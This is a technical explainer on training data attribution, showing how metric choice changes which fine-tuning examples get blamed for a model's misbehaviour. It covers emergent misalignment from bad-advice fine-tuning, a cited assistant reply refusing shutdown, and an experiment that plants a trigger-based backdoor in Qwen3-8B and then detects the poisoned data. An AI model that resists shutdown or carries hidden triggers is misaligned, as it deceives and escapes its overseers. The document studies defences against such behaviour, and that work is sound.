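# How the choice of metric determines which training data is held responsible for a model's misbehaviour

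## Training data attribution and the place of the metric in it

Training data attribution estimates how a model's behaviour would change if someone removed, reweighted or altered particular training examples. Developers use it to find mislabelled data, to choose data for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset) and to look for the source of unwanted behaviour. An attribution method takes a trained model, its training set and a metric, which is a number computed from the model to represent the behaviour, and scores every training example. Developers can usually choose among several metrics for the same behaviour, and the choice can change which examples score highest.

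In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe career advice. The model then gave harmful answers on subjects far from careers. The test questions cover burning cooking oil, scuba diving and what the model would do as ruler of the world. A judge, which is a language model that scores another model's responses, rated more than 95% of the answers as aligned with human values before the fine-tuning and about 45% as misaligned afterwards. A developer who wanted to delete the fifth of the dataset that contributes most to this change could not identify it by reading the examples, since all of them contain bad advice.

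The spread from bad career advice to bad answers in general is an instance of emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful or faulty examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery to Jan Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o solely on insecure code and got a model that told users to electrocute themselves. The paper counts a change as emergent only if it appears on prompts and in content outside the training domain and is not just a loss of capability. More bad medical advice from a model trained on bad medical advice therefore does not count.

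Most studies of the phenomenon report a misalignment rate. In the usual version a judge scores each response from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. Researchers set aside the responses with coherence of 50 or less, and the rate is the share of the remainder with alignment below 30. Paulo and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 9 and counted scores below 3. (The rate moves with the questions, the judge and the cut-offs, as Domingues and colleagues point out.)

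### From "harmful advice" to a number

"Harmful advice" is a construct, a property that we cannot observe directly and have to infer from text. Its operationalization is the rule that turns it into a metric, which consists of the prompts, the scoring and the threshold. Paulo and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions and had the model Qwen 3 32B score them. Their metric is the share of the 440 answers that scored below a threshold of 3. They report that a slightly different threshold, or the plain average score, gave qualitatively the same results.

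Other rules would have been just as natural. On questions inside the narrow training domain, the misalignment rate was about 95% rather than 45%. Two developers might both say they are tracing harmful advice, but if one means bad career advice and the other means bad advice on any subject, they are tracing different quantities.

Most attribution methods that avoid retraining need the gradient of the metric, which is how much the metric changes when each of the model's parameters changes slightly. A count of low-scoring answers has no usable gradient, because the model samples discrete words, a second model scores them, and a cut-off turns each score into yes or no. *Uncovering Scaling Laws for Large Language Models via Inverse Problems* (2025) describes the same difficulty for judges and other common metrics, and proposes techniques from reinforcement learning to get around it. The usual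 remedy is a surrogate, a differentiable quantity that replaces the metric in the calculation.

Paulo and colleagues built their metric from the judge's scores. For each question, they subtracted the average score of the ten answers from each answer's score and used the difference to weight that answer's gradient. If the average is 5, an answer that scored 2 gets a weight of −3 and one that scored 8 gets +3. Features shared by all ten answers, such as being in English, largely cancel, leaving the contrast between better and worse answers.

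A simpler surrogate is the loss on one chosen response, which is low when the model gives that exact text a high probability. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, object that no single response can represent a trait like sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which can take many forms. They add that a single test example biases the scores towards training examples that share its wording. Their alternative metric is how strongly the model's internal activations point in a direction associated with the trait.

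### Leave-one-out retraining and the influence function

Leave-one-out retraining directly measures what one example contributes by training the model again without it and recomputing the metric. For the career advice dataset, this would take 5,900 training runs. Even that is too few, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for every filtered dataset they tested. At that rate, leave-one-out retraining would take 70,800 runs.

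Because training is random, researchers must also choose which change in its possible outcomes to measure. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat the outcome of training as a probability distribution over models and study how removing an example changes that distribution. In a small regression task, removing one example moved the average prediction most, while removing a different one changed the distribution most, mainly by making the predictions more uncertain.

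Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics that Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, introduced to deep learning, avoid the retraining. Instead of deleting an example, one asks what would happen if it counted very slightly more. Write θ for the parameters, ℓ(z) for the loss on training example z, and φ for the metric. Training chooses θ to minimise the average loss, so at the minimum the gradient of the average loss is zero. Give z a small extra weight ε, and the condition for the new minimum is that this gradient plus ε∇ℓ(z) equals zero. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

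H · dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(z) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

That is the movement of the parameters. Multiplying it by the sensitivity of the metric to the parameters gives the influence of z:

**I(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)**

The rightmost factor, ∇ℓ(z), is the gradient of the training loss on the example z. It points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and the minus sign is there because training moves the parameters the opposite way. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how steeply that loss curves in each direction around the trained parameters. Its inverse enlarges movement in the flat directions, where the parameters can shift without raising the loss on the other examples much. ∇φ is the gradient of the metric, and it is the only factor that depends on the metric. For a given trained model, a developer who switches from one definition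 of harmful advice to another therefore changes only ∇φ.

Positive influence here means that giving the example more weight raises the metric. When the metric measures misbehaviour, the examples with the highest positive scores are the implicated data. Removing one of n examples changes its weight by −1/n, so the predicted effect on the metric is −I(z)/n. Sign conventions vary in the literature, and confusing them leads to deleting examples from the wrong end of the ranking. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives a positive score to examples that reduce the loss on a test example, and judges often give their highest score to the best answer.

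As a toy example of the formula, let the training data be the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and let the model be a single parameter θ that minimises half the squared distance to them, averaged over the five. The best θ is the mean, 4. If the metric is θ itself, then H and ∇φ are both 1, and ∇ℓ for the last number is 4 − 10 = −6, so its influence is +6. The predicted effect of removing it is −6/5, or −1.2. The mean of the other four is 2.5, so the actual change is −1.5. The prediction has the right sign but is somewhat too small, because it extrapolates linearly from an infinitesimal change in the example's weight to its complete removal. The approximation improves with a larger dataset, because each example matters less. When Koh and Liang removed images one at a time from the training data of a simple handwritten-digit classifier, the predicted and actual changes matched closely.

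For a model with seven billion parameters, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to store or invert. Most practical methods differ in how they handle this, but those described here all need someone to supply φ. Gradient similarity leaves H out and compares the directions of ∇φ and ∇ℓ(z). TracIn (Garima and colleagues) adds up such comparisons over checkpoints saved during training. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) compresses the gradients by random projection, treats the network as approximately a logistic regression, and averages over a handful of trained models. EK-FAC keeps the curvature but approximates it layer by layer from much smaller matrices that take little compute to invert. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used it on models of up to 52 billion parameters.

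### What "responsible" means here

In training data attribution, an example is responsible for a behaviour if the metric would be lower without it or with less weight on it. Responsibility in this sense means a counterfactual contribution. It does not imply that the example is false or harmful, or that anyone is at fault for including it.

Grosse and colleagues looked for the training passages that most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For their largest model, these included a scene from a science fiction novel in which a crew prepares to leave the computer Hal behind, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. Neither passage is an error, and a filter for harmful content would be unlikely to remove either.

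Every example in the career advice case was harmful, but the degree of harm was a poor predictor of influence. Paulo and colleagues compared their influence scores with those of WildGuard, a classifier of harmful prompts and responses. Removing the 20% of examples that WildGuard rated most harmful did not significantly change the misalignment rate, while removing the 20% with the highest influence lowered it from about 45% to about 40%. WildGuard was not calibrated to grade examples that are all unsafe, which puts it at some disadvantage in this comparison. Low-influence examples can also cause harm, since a model trained only on them still became misaligned.

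Duplicate examples show the gap between contribution and content even more clearly. Garima and colleagues note that if a dataset contains an example twice, deleting one copy may change nothing, even when the two together matter a great deal. Each copy then has a leave-one-out influence near zero.

### Three choices behind every score

An influence score, then, depends on more than the example and the model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, define it relative to a specification with three parts: the metric, the change made to the data, and the retraining process that leads from the changed data to a changed model. Given all three, the exact influence is the expected difference between the metric on the changed model and the metric on the original one. The common methods fill in the parts differently, by their account:

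| Method | Usual metric | Change to the data | Retraining process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Loss on a test example | More weight on the example | One update step |
| TracIn and similar | Loss on a test example | More weight on the example | Steps added up along the training run |
| Influence function | Loss on a test example | Infinitesimally more weight | Re-optimisation near the current parameters |
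| Leave-one-out | The behaviour of interest | Removal | Training again |

Two methods can therefore disagree about the same dataset for two reasons. One is approximation error, the gap between an estimated influence and the exact influence under the same specification. The other is specification mismatch, where the methods estimate different quantities and can both be exactly right. In the toy dataset, −1.2 approximates the effect of deleting the number 10, with an error of 0.3. The value +6 is the exact rate at which θ responds to a little extra weight on that number, which is a different quantity from the effect of deleting it.

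Influence functions often predict leave-one-out retraining badly in neural networks, and for some years researchers commonly took this to mean that the method was fragile. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found that most of the discrepancy arose because the two methods measure different things. Retraining starts from random weights, whereas the influence function describes an adjustment to the weights the model already has. In practice, researchers also add a damping term to make the Hessian H invertible, which keeps the new parameters close to the old ones. And if the network had not finished training, part of the change on retraining comes simply from training for longer. For most of the networks, the errors from the linear approximation and from solving the equations inexactly were at least ten times smaller than the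 effects of these differences.

Approximation error can still be serious. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) found in simulations that agreement with the true influence fell quickly as the random projection became more severe. But a better estimator or more compute reduces this error but not mismatch. This matters most for surrogates, which are part of the specification. A developer who cares about the judge's verdict but uses the loss on one response can compute the influence on that loss perfectly and still delete the wrong data. Li and colleagues observe that loss remains the common default and that researchers seldom examine whether it captures the behaviour they care about; in their experiments, changing only the metric reordered exact rankings.

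The practical safeguard is to remove the implicated data, retrain the model, and measure whether the behaviour changed. This can reveal a bad estimator or a bad surrogate, but not a bad operationalization if the developer measures the retrained model with the same prompts, judge and threshold that produced the ranking.

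## Why two metrics can rank the same training data differently

The metric enters the influence formula only through its gradient, so two metrics rank the same data differently when the same change in the parameters affects them differently. The derivation and small numerical examples below are this reference's own, worked out from the influence formula.

Suppose there are n training examples. Write the gradient of each example's loss as a row, and stack the rows into a matrix G. Write g for the gradient of the metric. Applying the influence formula to all the rows at once gives a vector with one score per example:

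**s = −G H⁻¹ g**

A second metric has its own gradient and hence its own score vector, with the same G and H. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors measures their agreement. It is 1 when the scores are proportional, 0 when the vectors are at right angles and −1 when one set of scores is the other reversed. Its numerator is the dot product

**s₁ · s₂ = g₁ᵀ (H⁻¹ GᵀG H⁻¹) g₂**

and its denominator is the product of the two lengths. The matrix in brackets does not depend on either metric. It records how strongly the training examples push the parameters in each direction. Metrics agree when they respond alike to the directions in which the data can push the model, and a difference between them in any other direction has no effect on the ranking.

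Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) point out in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* that the gradients sum to zero at the minimum of the average training loss, so the scores for any metric do too. The cosine between two metrics' score vectors then equals their ordinary correlation across examples. This equality breaks if training penalises large parameters or stops early, but the difference seems small in practice. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that scores in neural networks average close to zero and that subtracting the mean has a negligible effect on correlations.

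The correlation between two score vectors also equals the correlation between the changes they predict when someone removes random sets of examples of a fixed size. Chen and colleagues use this to compare estimated scores with true ones, but the same algebra applies to two metrics. Broderick and colleagues note that the matrix in brackets, divided by n, is a standard estimate of how the fitted parameters would vary if one collected the training data again. So, to first order, two metrics agree about the data to the extent that they would rise and fall together across models trained on new samples.

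### A calculation with four examples

Suppose a model has two parameters, H is the identity matrix, and the training set contains four examples whose gradients sum to zero. Metric 1 has gradient (1, 0) and metric 2 has gradient (0, 1), so the first metric responds only to the first parameter and the second only to the second. Both measure misbehaviour, so lower is better.

| Example | Gradient of its loss | Score for metric 1 | Score for metric 2 |
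|---|---|---|---|
| a | (−3, 1) | 3 | −1 |
| b | (−1, −3) | 1 | 3 |
| c | (2, 2) | −2 | −2 |
| d | (2, 0) | −2 | 0 |

The dot product of the score columns is −3 + 3 + 4 + 0 = 4, and their lengths are √18 and √14, so the correlation is 4/√252, or about 0.25. The example most responsible is a under metric 1 and b under metric 2. Removing a is predicted to change metric 1 by −3/4 and metric 2 by +1/4, so a developer who deletes it based on metric 1 makes metric 2 worse.

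Retraining confirms this. A model that fits the mean of the points (3, −1), (1, 3), (−2, −2) and (−2, 0), with half the squared distance as its loss, has these gradients. Its trained parameters are (0, 0). Retraining without the first point changes them to (−1, 1/3), so metric 1 falls by 1 and metric 2 rises by 1/3. The linear prediction gets both signs right but underestimates both changes by the same factor.

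A positive correlation describes the dataset as a whole, so the two metrics can still conflict over a particular example. If the developer moved a little weight from the examples with positive metric 1 scores to those with negative ones, in proportion to the scores, metric 2 would fall by 4/18, or about 0.22, for every unit that metric 1 fell.

The two metrics here agree to some extent even though their gradients are at right angles, and the curvature H can make such metrics agree much more. Two other metrics, with gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), are also at right angles, and their scores correlate at 0.13 on the same four examples. If the loss curves ten times as sharply in the second parameter, so that H has 1 and 10 on its diagonal, the correlation rises to 0.99. This is because the data can then hardly move the second parameter, which is the only one the two metrics treat differently. Gradient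 similarity leaves H out and would give 0.13 in both cases, so how much two metrics seem to disagree depends partly on the attribution method.

### Transforming, averaging and adding metrics

The choice is often between versions of one measurement, such as the probability of a harmful answer and its logarithm, which are increasing functions of each other. By the chain rule, the gradient of f(m) is f′(m) times the gradient of m. On a single prompt, switching from m to f(m) therefore multiplies every gradient-based score by the same positive number and does not change the ranking. Li and colleagues prove that the ranking also stays the same for exact influence, with any strictly increasing f and however large the effects. All the candidate removals start from the same baseline, so ranking them by the change in the metric is the same as ranking them by its final value, and f preserves that order.

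Averaging over prompts removes the guarantee, because f′ usually differs between prompts. Suppose that metrics 1 and 2 are the log-probabilities of a harmful answer on two prompts, and that the model currently gives those answers probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. Under the mean log-probability, example a scores 1 and example b scores 2. Under the mean probability, they score 0.70 and 0.40, because converting a log-probability into a probability multiplies its gradient by the probability. The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.90 over all four examples, but they rank different examples first. Mean probability gives little weight to prompts on which harmful answers are rare, whereas mean log-probability counts a halving of the probability equally on every prompt.

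Randomness in training can also make a metric and its rescaled version rank the data differently. The proof assumes that each removal always produces the same model. If one removal always gives a metric of 4 and another gives 0 or 9 with equal chance, the second has the higher average (4.5 against 4), but the average of its square roots is lower (1.5 against 2). A developer who averages a metric over several training runs therefore cannot assume that a rescaled version would rank the data the same way.

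Because gradients add, a training example's score for a weighted sum of metrics is the same weighted sum of its scores for the individual metrics. In the four-example case, metric 1 plus metric 2 gives scores of 2, 4, −4 and −2. The exact effects of removing any number of examples add in the same way. Chen and colleagues use this rule to save compute. They build on MAGIC, a method that differentiates a metric backwards through the entire training run and needs a separate pass for every test prediction. One pass can also compute the scores for a weighted combination of predictions, so they measure a few well-chosen combinations and use them to estimate the individual scores.

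A composite index of misbehaviour therefore settles the ranking by fixing the weight of each metric, though the metrics still disagree. Changing a metric's units also changes its weight. If someone records metric 1 as a percentage instead of a fraction and adds it to metric 2 as before, a scores 299 and b scores 103, so the top example is now a instead of b.

The usual misalignment rate is the share of answers that are both coherent and misaligned, divided by the share that are coherent. Because it is a ratio, it does not obey the addition rule. To first order, an example's score for the rate is its score for the numerator, minus the rate times its score for the denominator, all divided by the denominator. A training example that makes more answers coherent without changing how many are both coherent and misaligned therefore gets a negative score, which makes it look protective.

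### Thresholds

The gradient of a metric with a hard cut-off is zero everywhere except at the cut-off, where it is undefined. The attribution formula would therefore give every training example a score of zero, so the metric needs a differentiable surrogate, whose gradient then determines the ranking.

One option is to measure the distance to the cut-off. Broderick and colleagues did this to find how few observations one must drop to overturn an economics paper's conclusion. Statistical significance is a yes-or-no outcome, so they differentiated the lower end of the confidence interval and looked for the observations whose removal would bring it down to zero. They applied the method to a study of a lottery for public health insurance in Oregon, with roughly 22,000 survey respondents. One outcome was the number of days in the past month on which poor health did not interfere with usual activities.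 Dropping 10 people made the effect of insurance on this outcome non-significant, and dropping 73 reversed its sign.

Most of that difference arises because the lower end of the interval was only about 0.21 days above zero, while the estimate was 1.32 days above it, so the difference is not evidence that the two metrics rank people very differently. But their gradients do differ, because the interval also depends on the standard error. An observation can contribute to significance by making the estimate more precise, even if it doesn't change the estimate.

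For language models, another option is to weight the gradients of sampled answers by the judge's scores, as Paulo and colleagues did. The gradient of the expected share of low-scoring answers has the same form, except that an answer gets weight 1 if its score falls below the cut-off and 0 otherwise. The threshold and the average score therefore differ only in how they weight the answers. If most answers are either very good or very bad, the two sets of weights correspond closely, apart from their sign, and the rankings should be close. If many answers lie near the cut-off, the threshold gives different weights to answers of almost equal quality, and the rankings can diverge.

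### Metric signal, interaction kernel, training signal

The gradient g combines two things that a developer can change separately, which are the prompts and the way of scoring the outputs. Li and colleagues separate them. A metric depends on the parameters through the model's outputs on the test prompt, and the training loss depends on them through the outputs on the training example. Applying the chain rule to both gradients turns the influence of example z on a metric at prompt q into a product of three factors:

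**I = −bᵀ K t, with K = J_q R J_zᵀ**

Here b is the metric signal, the rate at which the metric changes with each output on the test prompt q. The training signal t is the rate at which the training loss changes with each output on the training example z. The interaction kernel K describes how a correction to the outputs on z carries over to the outputs on q. In K, J_q and J_z are the matrices of derivatives of the outputs on q and z with respect to the parameters, and R describes how the training process responds to a push on the parameters. For influence functions R is H⁻¹, and for a single update step it is the learning rate times the identity.

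This extends Ren and Sutherland's decomposition of how one training step changes a network's predictions. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out their version, in which the first factor is always the derivative of the log-probabilities. Li and colleagues allow any differentiable metric in place of the log-probabilities and add the response R.

A small case shows what the metric signal does. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.7 and two wrong classes 0.2 and 0.1. The outputs are the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Four common metrics on this one test example have these signals:

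| Metric | Correct class | First wrong class | Second wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Log-odds of the correct class | 1 | −0.67 | −0.33 |
| Margin over the strongest rival | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Logit of the correct class | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The log-odds signal is the loss signal divided by −0.3, so it gives the same ranking in reverse, as expected, since loss measures error and log-odds measures correctness. The margin omits the weaker rival, and the plain logit omits both rivals. In Li and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers, the margin ranking was closer than the logit ranking to the loss ranking.

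Changing the scoring rule but not the prompts changes only b. New prompts change K as well, so the same scoring rule can lead to different data being held responsible. The number of outputs also limits how much the rankings can differ. If a model produces a single number, b is a single number too, and all metrics on one prompt give the same ranking or its reverse. A language model produces a value for every word in its vocabulary at every position of the answer, so the rankings can differ in many more ways.

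*Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) observes that the kernel can also change during training, as the network's measure of similarity develops. Two metrics may therefore agree at one checkpoint and disagree at a later one.

### Agreement along one direction

If several metrics all depend on the same direction in the model, such as a general tendency to give harmful answers, their gradients are nearly proportional, and so are their scores. A developer would then lose little by choosing the most convenient metric.

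Two metrics can also rank examples similarly because of the training data itself. If every training gradient lies along a single line, every metric that responds to that direction produces the same ranking or its exact reverse, whatever the metric measures. This could happen to some degree in a narrow fine-tuning set, where the examples resemble one another. Rankings may also agree because some examples have large gradients and change the model a great deal in many respects. High agreement between a metric of sycophancy and a metric of harmful advice is therefore weak evidence that the two behaviours have a common cause.

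Researchers who attribute generated music to training recordings have built checks for whether the same recordings score highest for every generated piece. *ARIA* (2026) arranges the scores in a matrix with one column per generated piece, then uses singular value decomposition to break the matrix into separate patterns ordered by size. If the first pattern accounts for nearly all of the matrix and has about the same weight in each column, the top-scoring recordings are the same for every piece. This check can miss the problem when the shared structure is spread over several patterns, so *ARIA* also compares the columns pair by pair. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026) divides each standardised score into a global part (the training example's average over all generated pieces), a part shared within a group of pieces, and a specific remainder.

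The same subtraction could help with metrics of misbehaviour. A developer could score each training example for a broad set of unrelated behaviours, subtract its average score from its score on each of the two metrics of interest, and see whether the metrics still agree.

### Larger removals

Apart from the exact results on transformations and sums, all of this is a first-order account of small changes in the weights of the examples. Broderick and colleagues prove that, for smooth problems, when a small fraction α of the data is removed, the error of the linear prediction is at most proportional to α, while their bound on the effect shrinks only as √α. They do not expect the constants in these bounds to be useful in practice, and a developer who filters out a fifth of a dataset is removing far too much for the theorem to give much assurance.

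Influence functions can rank the effects of larger removals accurately, at least for simple models. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) removed groups of between 0.25% and 25% of the training data from logistic regression models on five datasets. They built 1,700 groups for each dataset and chose many of them to be similar or highly influential, so that the approximation would be as inaccurate as possible. The predicted effects were often much too small, but their rank correlation with the actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99. If predictions rank groups this well for each of two metrics, a large disagreement between the metrics would probably remain after retraining. Koh and colleagues also construct cases in which the correlation breaks down, so it is not guaranteed to hold for a fine-tuned language model.

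Adding up the effects of individual examples can select the wrong set because examples interact. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen even in linear regression, where each individual effect is easy to compute exactly. Near-duplicates amplify one another's effects. If a dataset contains four copies of an example, each with a leverage (a measure of how unusual its inputs are) of 0.2, removing all four has 16 times the effect of removing one. Other examples cancel each other's effects, so removing the two with the largest individual effects can change the metric less than removing only one of them.

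Interactions of this kind change how far and in which direction a removal moves the parameters. For a given removal and training run, that movement is still the same for every metric. Metrics with different gradients can still score its effect differently, but the agreement between metrics computed from single-example scores may no longer reflect how much they differ.

The influence formula's accuracy can also depend on the metric. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves in every direction, but in large networks the loss is flat in many directions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that, under weaker assumptions, the formula still describes the result of long training, except for movement along the flat directions. This omission does not matter if the metric stays constant along those directions. In their test, on a network that predicted the strength of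 concrete, the metric's gradient had only a tiny component along them. A metric of misbehaviour on prompts unlike anything in the training data might change more along these directions, because the training loss does little to constrain the model's behaviour on such prompts.

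## Experiments that change only the metric

Two metrics can in principle rank the same data differently, but measuring how much they differ in real models requires an experiment that changes only the metric and keeps the model, the data and the attribution method the same. Li and colleagues did this in four settings. In the first, they could compute influence exactly. In the other three, they planted faults in the training data, so they knew which examples a good attribution should find.

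### Exact rankings from a simple classifier

Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier (multinomial logistic regression) on 20,000 images from FashionMNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. A slight penalty on large parameters gives the training loss a single minimum, which the optimiser can reach almost perfectly. From that minimum, they took one gradient step on each of 1,000 training images and measured how much each step changed the metric on each of 1,000 test images. The comparison uses these measured changes with no linear approximation, so any difference between two rankings is due to the metric.

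The experiments used Kendall's τ to compare each ranking with the ranking by loss, after flipping the sign of the loss so that higher means better. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of training examples that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Metric compared with loss | Kendall's τ | Overlap of the top 5% | Examples with the same sign |
|---|---|---|---|
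| Soft margin | 1.000 | 100% | 100% |
| Hard margin (correct class minus strongest rival) | 0.747 | 93% | 82% |
| Logit of the correct class | 0.408 | 79% | 57% |

The soft margin is an increasing function of the probability of the correct class, so its perfect agreement with the loss only confirms the result about transformed metrics. A τ of 0.747 means that about 87% of pairs keep their order, and a τ of 0.408 means about 70%. The last column is more worrying for anyone who deletes data, because the loss and the logit agree only slightly more often than chance on whether a training image helps or hurts.

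For example, suppose the test image is a shirt, and the model gives it probabilities of 0.6 for shirt, 0.35 for T-shirt and 0.05 for pullover. The training image is a pullover, with probabilities of 0.55 for pullover, 0.4 for T-shirt and 0.05 for shirt. A training step on this image raises the pullover logit and lowers the T-shirt and shirt logits, in proportion to +0.45, −0.4 and −0.05. If the two images overlap at all, the logits on the test image move in the same proportions. The shirt logit falls, so the pullover image counts as harmful by that metric. But the logit for T-shirt, the main rival, falls eight times as much, so the loss on the shirt also falls. Under the logit metric, almost every training image from another class counts as harmful to the shirt, even though many of them reduce its loss.

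How much the metrics disagree depends on the model. On a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs of animals and vehicles, the hard margin agreed with the loss much more closely (0.944), but the logit agreed only slightly more closely (0.501).

Replacing the single gradient step with the influence function's response changed the ranking more than changing the metric did. When Li and colleagues made this replacement and kept the loss as the metric, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a τ of 0.043. Replacing removal with extra weight changed the ranking less, with τ between 0.98 and 0.77 depending on how much weight they added.

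### Finding wrong labels

In the second experiment, Li and colleagues mislabelled a fifth of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures and trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on all 45,000. They held back another 5,000 correctly labelled pictures and computed the metric on those. A good attribution should identify the mislabelled pictures as the ones that most damage the model's performance on those 5,000.

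They scored each ranking by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. One way to compute it is to go down the ranking, note at each faulty example what share of the examples so far are faulty, and average those shares. A ranking with every fault at the top scores 1, and a random one scores about the proportion of faults in the data, which is 0.2 here.

The attribution methods were gradient similarity, TracIn and LiSSA, an iterative way of approximating the inverse Hessian in the influence formula.

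| Method | Metric | AUPRC | Wrong labels in the top 1% | Wrong labels in the top 10% | Accuracy change after removing the top 10% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Loss | 0.401 | 84% | 51% | +0.6 |
| | Logit | 0.345 | 99.5% | 39% | −0.4 |
| | Hard margin | 0.402 | 90% | 51% | +0.2 |
| TracIn | Loss | 0.349 | 81% | 54% | +1.1 |
| | Logit | 0.602 | 97% | 83% | +3.2 |
| | Hard margin | 0.468 | 90% | 70% | +2.2 |
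| LiSSA | Loss | 0.535 | 96% | 65% | +1.4 |
| | Logit | 0.421 | 99.5% | 49% | +0.1 |
| | Hard margin | 0.587 | 99% | 78% | +2.2 |
| Random order | None | 0.198 | 19% | 20% | −1.7 |

Switching the metric from the loss to the logit turns TracIn from a mediocre detector of wrong labels into the best in the table, but makes LiSSA worse. So the best metric for finding wrong labels depends on the attribution method, even for one model and one dataset.

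The best metric also depends on how many pictures the developer plans to check or delete. With gradient similarity or LiSSA, almost all of the top 1% of pictures ranked by the logit have wrong labels, which would suit a developer who plans to check 450 pictures by hand. But the logit is the worst of the three metrics for deleting 4,500 pictures. With LiSSA, the choice between the loss and the margin also depends on the percentage of wrong labels, which a developer with a real dataset usually does not know. The loss did better when 5% or 10% of labels were wrong, and the margin did better from 20% upwards.

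The result also depends on how success is measured. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) runs a similar test with a tenth of the labels flipped and scores it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example ranks above a randomly chosen clean one. By AUROC, TracIn with the loss scores 0.501 in Li and colleagues' experiment, no better than chance, although more than half of the examples in its top tenth are mislabelled. AUROC gives equal weight to the order of the whole list, but someone who deletes data only cares about the top.

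For TracIn and LiSSA, the metric that detected wrong labels best also gave the largest gain in test accuracy when Li and colleagues removed the top-ranked 10% of training examples and retrained. TracIn's gain was 3.2 points with the logit ranking and 1.1 with the loss ranking. That difference is probably real, but I would not rely on the smaller ones, because each number is based on only three runs.

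Li and colleagues' results for smaller removals are another reason for caution. Removing a random 1% of the pictures lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, while removing a random 5% lowered it by only 0.8. The researchers attribute the poor results at 1% to instability at the top of the rankings, but that can't explain the drop after random removal, which uses no ranking. Something else about the retraining probably lowered accuracy at 1%, so comparisons between metrics are more reliable than any single gain or loss.

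### Two kinds of corrupted answer

In the third experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters, on 5,000 multiple-choice questions from ScienceQA, a collection of school science problems with written explanations. In 500 of the examples, they changed the answer and kept the explanation. For instance, a question about the length of a car key kept its correct explanation, that two inches is the better estimate, but the answer became the letter for two feet. In another 500, they kept the right answer but took the explanation from a different question, so a question about which word is the odd one out was paired with a remark that water is wet.

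The experiment used four metrics, all computed on clean validation questions: the loss on the whole response, the loss on the explanation alone, the logit of the answer letter, and the margin of that letter over the highest-scoring alternative. Each metric was paired with four attribution methods: gradient similarity, TracIn, TRAK and LESS (a gradient-based method for selecting fine-tuning data). A random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.1 for either fault.

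The two answer metrics identified the corrupted answers with an AUPRC between 0.64 and 0.94, depending on the method. The explanation loss scored between 0.11 and 0.13, barely above chance. For corrupted explanations, the explanation loss worked better than the answer margin, with gradient similarity scoring 0.596 and 0.242 respectively. The same reversal occurred in two other models, Gemma-2-9B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

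The metric signal from the influence decomposition explains this. The answer logit depends only on the model's output at the answer letter, and the explanation loss depends only on the output at the positions before it. The loss on the whole response covers both but averages over every token, so in a 40-token response the answer letter gets a fortieth of the weight. Consistent with this weighting, the whole-response loss was better at finding corrupted explanations than corrupted answers.

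Li and colleagues also tested how much the training and metric signals matter by adding them to representation similarity, which compares the model's internal activations on two examples and ignores both the training labels and the metric. On corrupted answers, representation similarity alone scored 0.100, the same as chance. Multiplying in both the training signal and the metric signal for the answer logit raised the score to 0.984, above all four gradient-based methods. With either signal alone, on the same layer, the score was 0.052, which is worse than chance.

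### A planted trigger

In the fourth experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on another 5,000 ScienceQA examples, of which 500 taught it to answer wrongly when the prompt contained both a particular context label and a trigger phrase. A further 500 were decoys that had the trigger phrase in a different context and kept the right answer. After training, the model gave the planted wrong answer on 80.9% of prompts that met both conditions and was right on about 94% of the controls.

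TracIn identified the poisoned examples with an AUPRC of 0.872 when the metric was the answer logit, 0.481 when it was the loss on the whole response, and 0.104 when it was the explanation loss. The whole-response result varied widely across the three training runs. No other gradient-based method exceeded 0.221 with any metric, so a good metric helped little here without a suitable method.

Li and colleagues then removed the 500 top-ranked examples and retrained:

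| Examples removed | Share of the poison removed | Planted wrong answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn, answer logit | 84% | 5.3% |
| TracIn, answer margin | 75% | 5.1% |
| TracIn, whole-response loss | 50% | 56.3% |
| TracIn, explanation loss | 11% | 79.5% |
| Random | 11% | 80.9% |
| All the poison, and nothing else | 100% | 5.0% |

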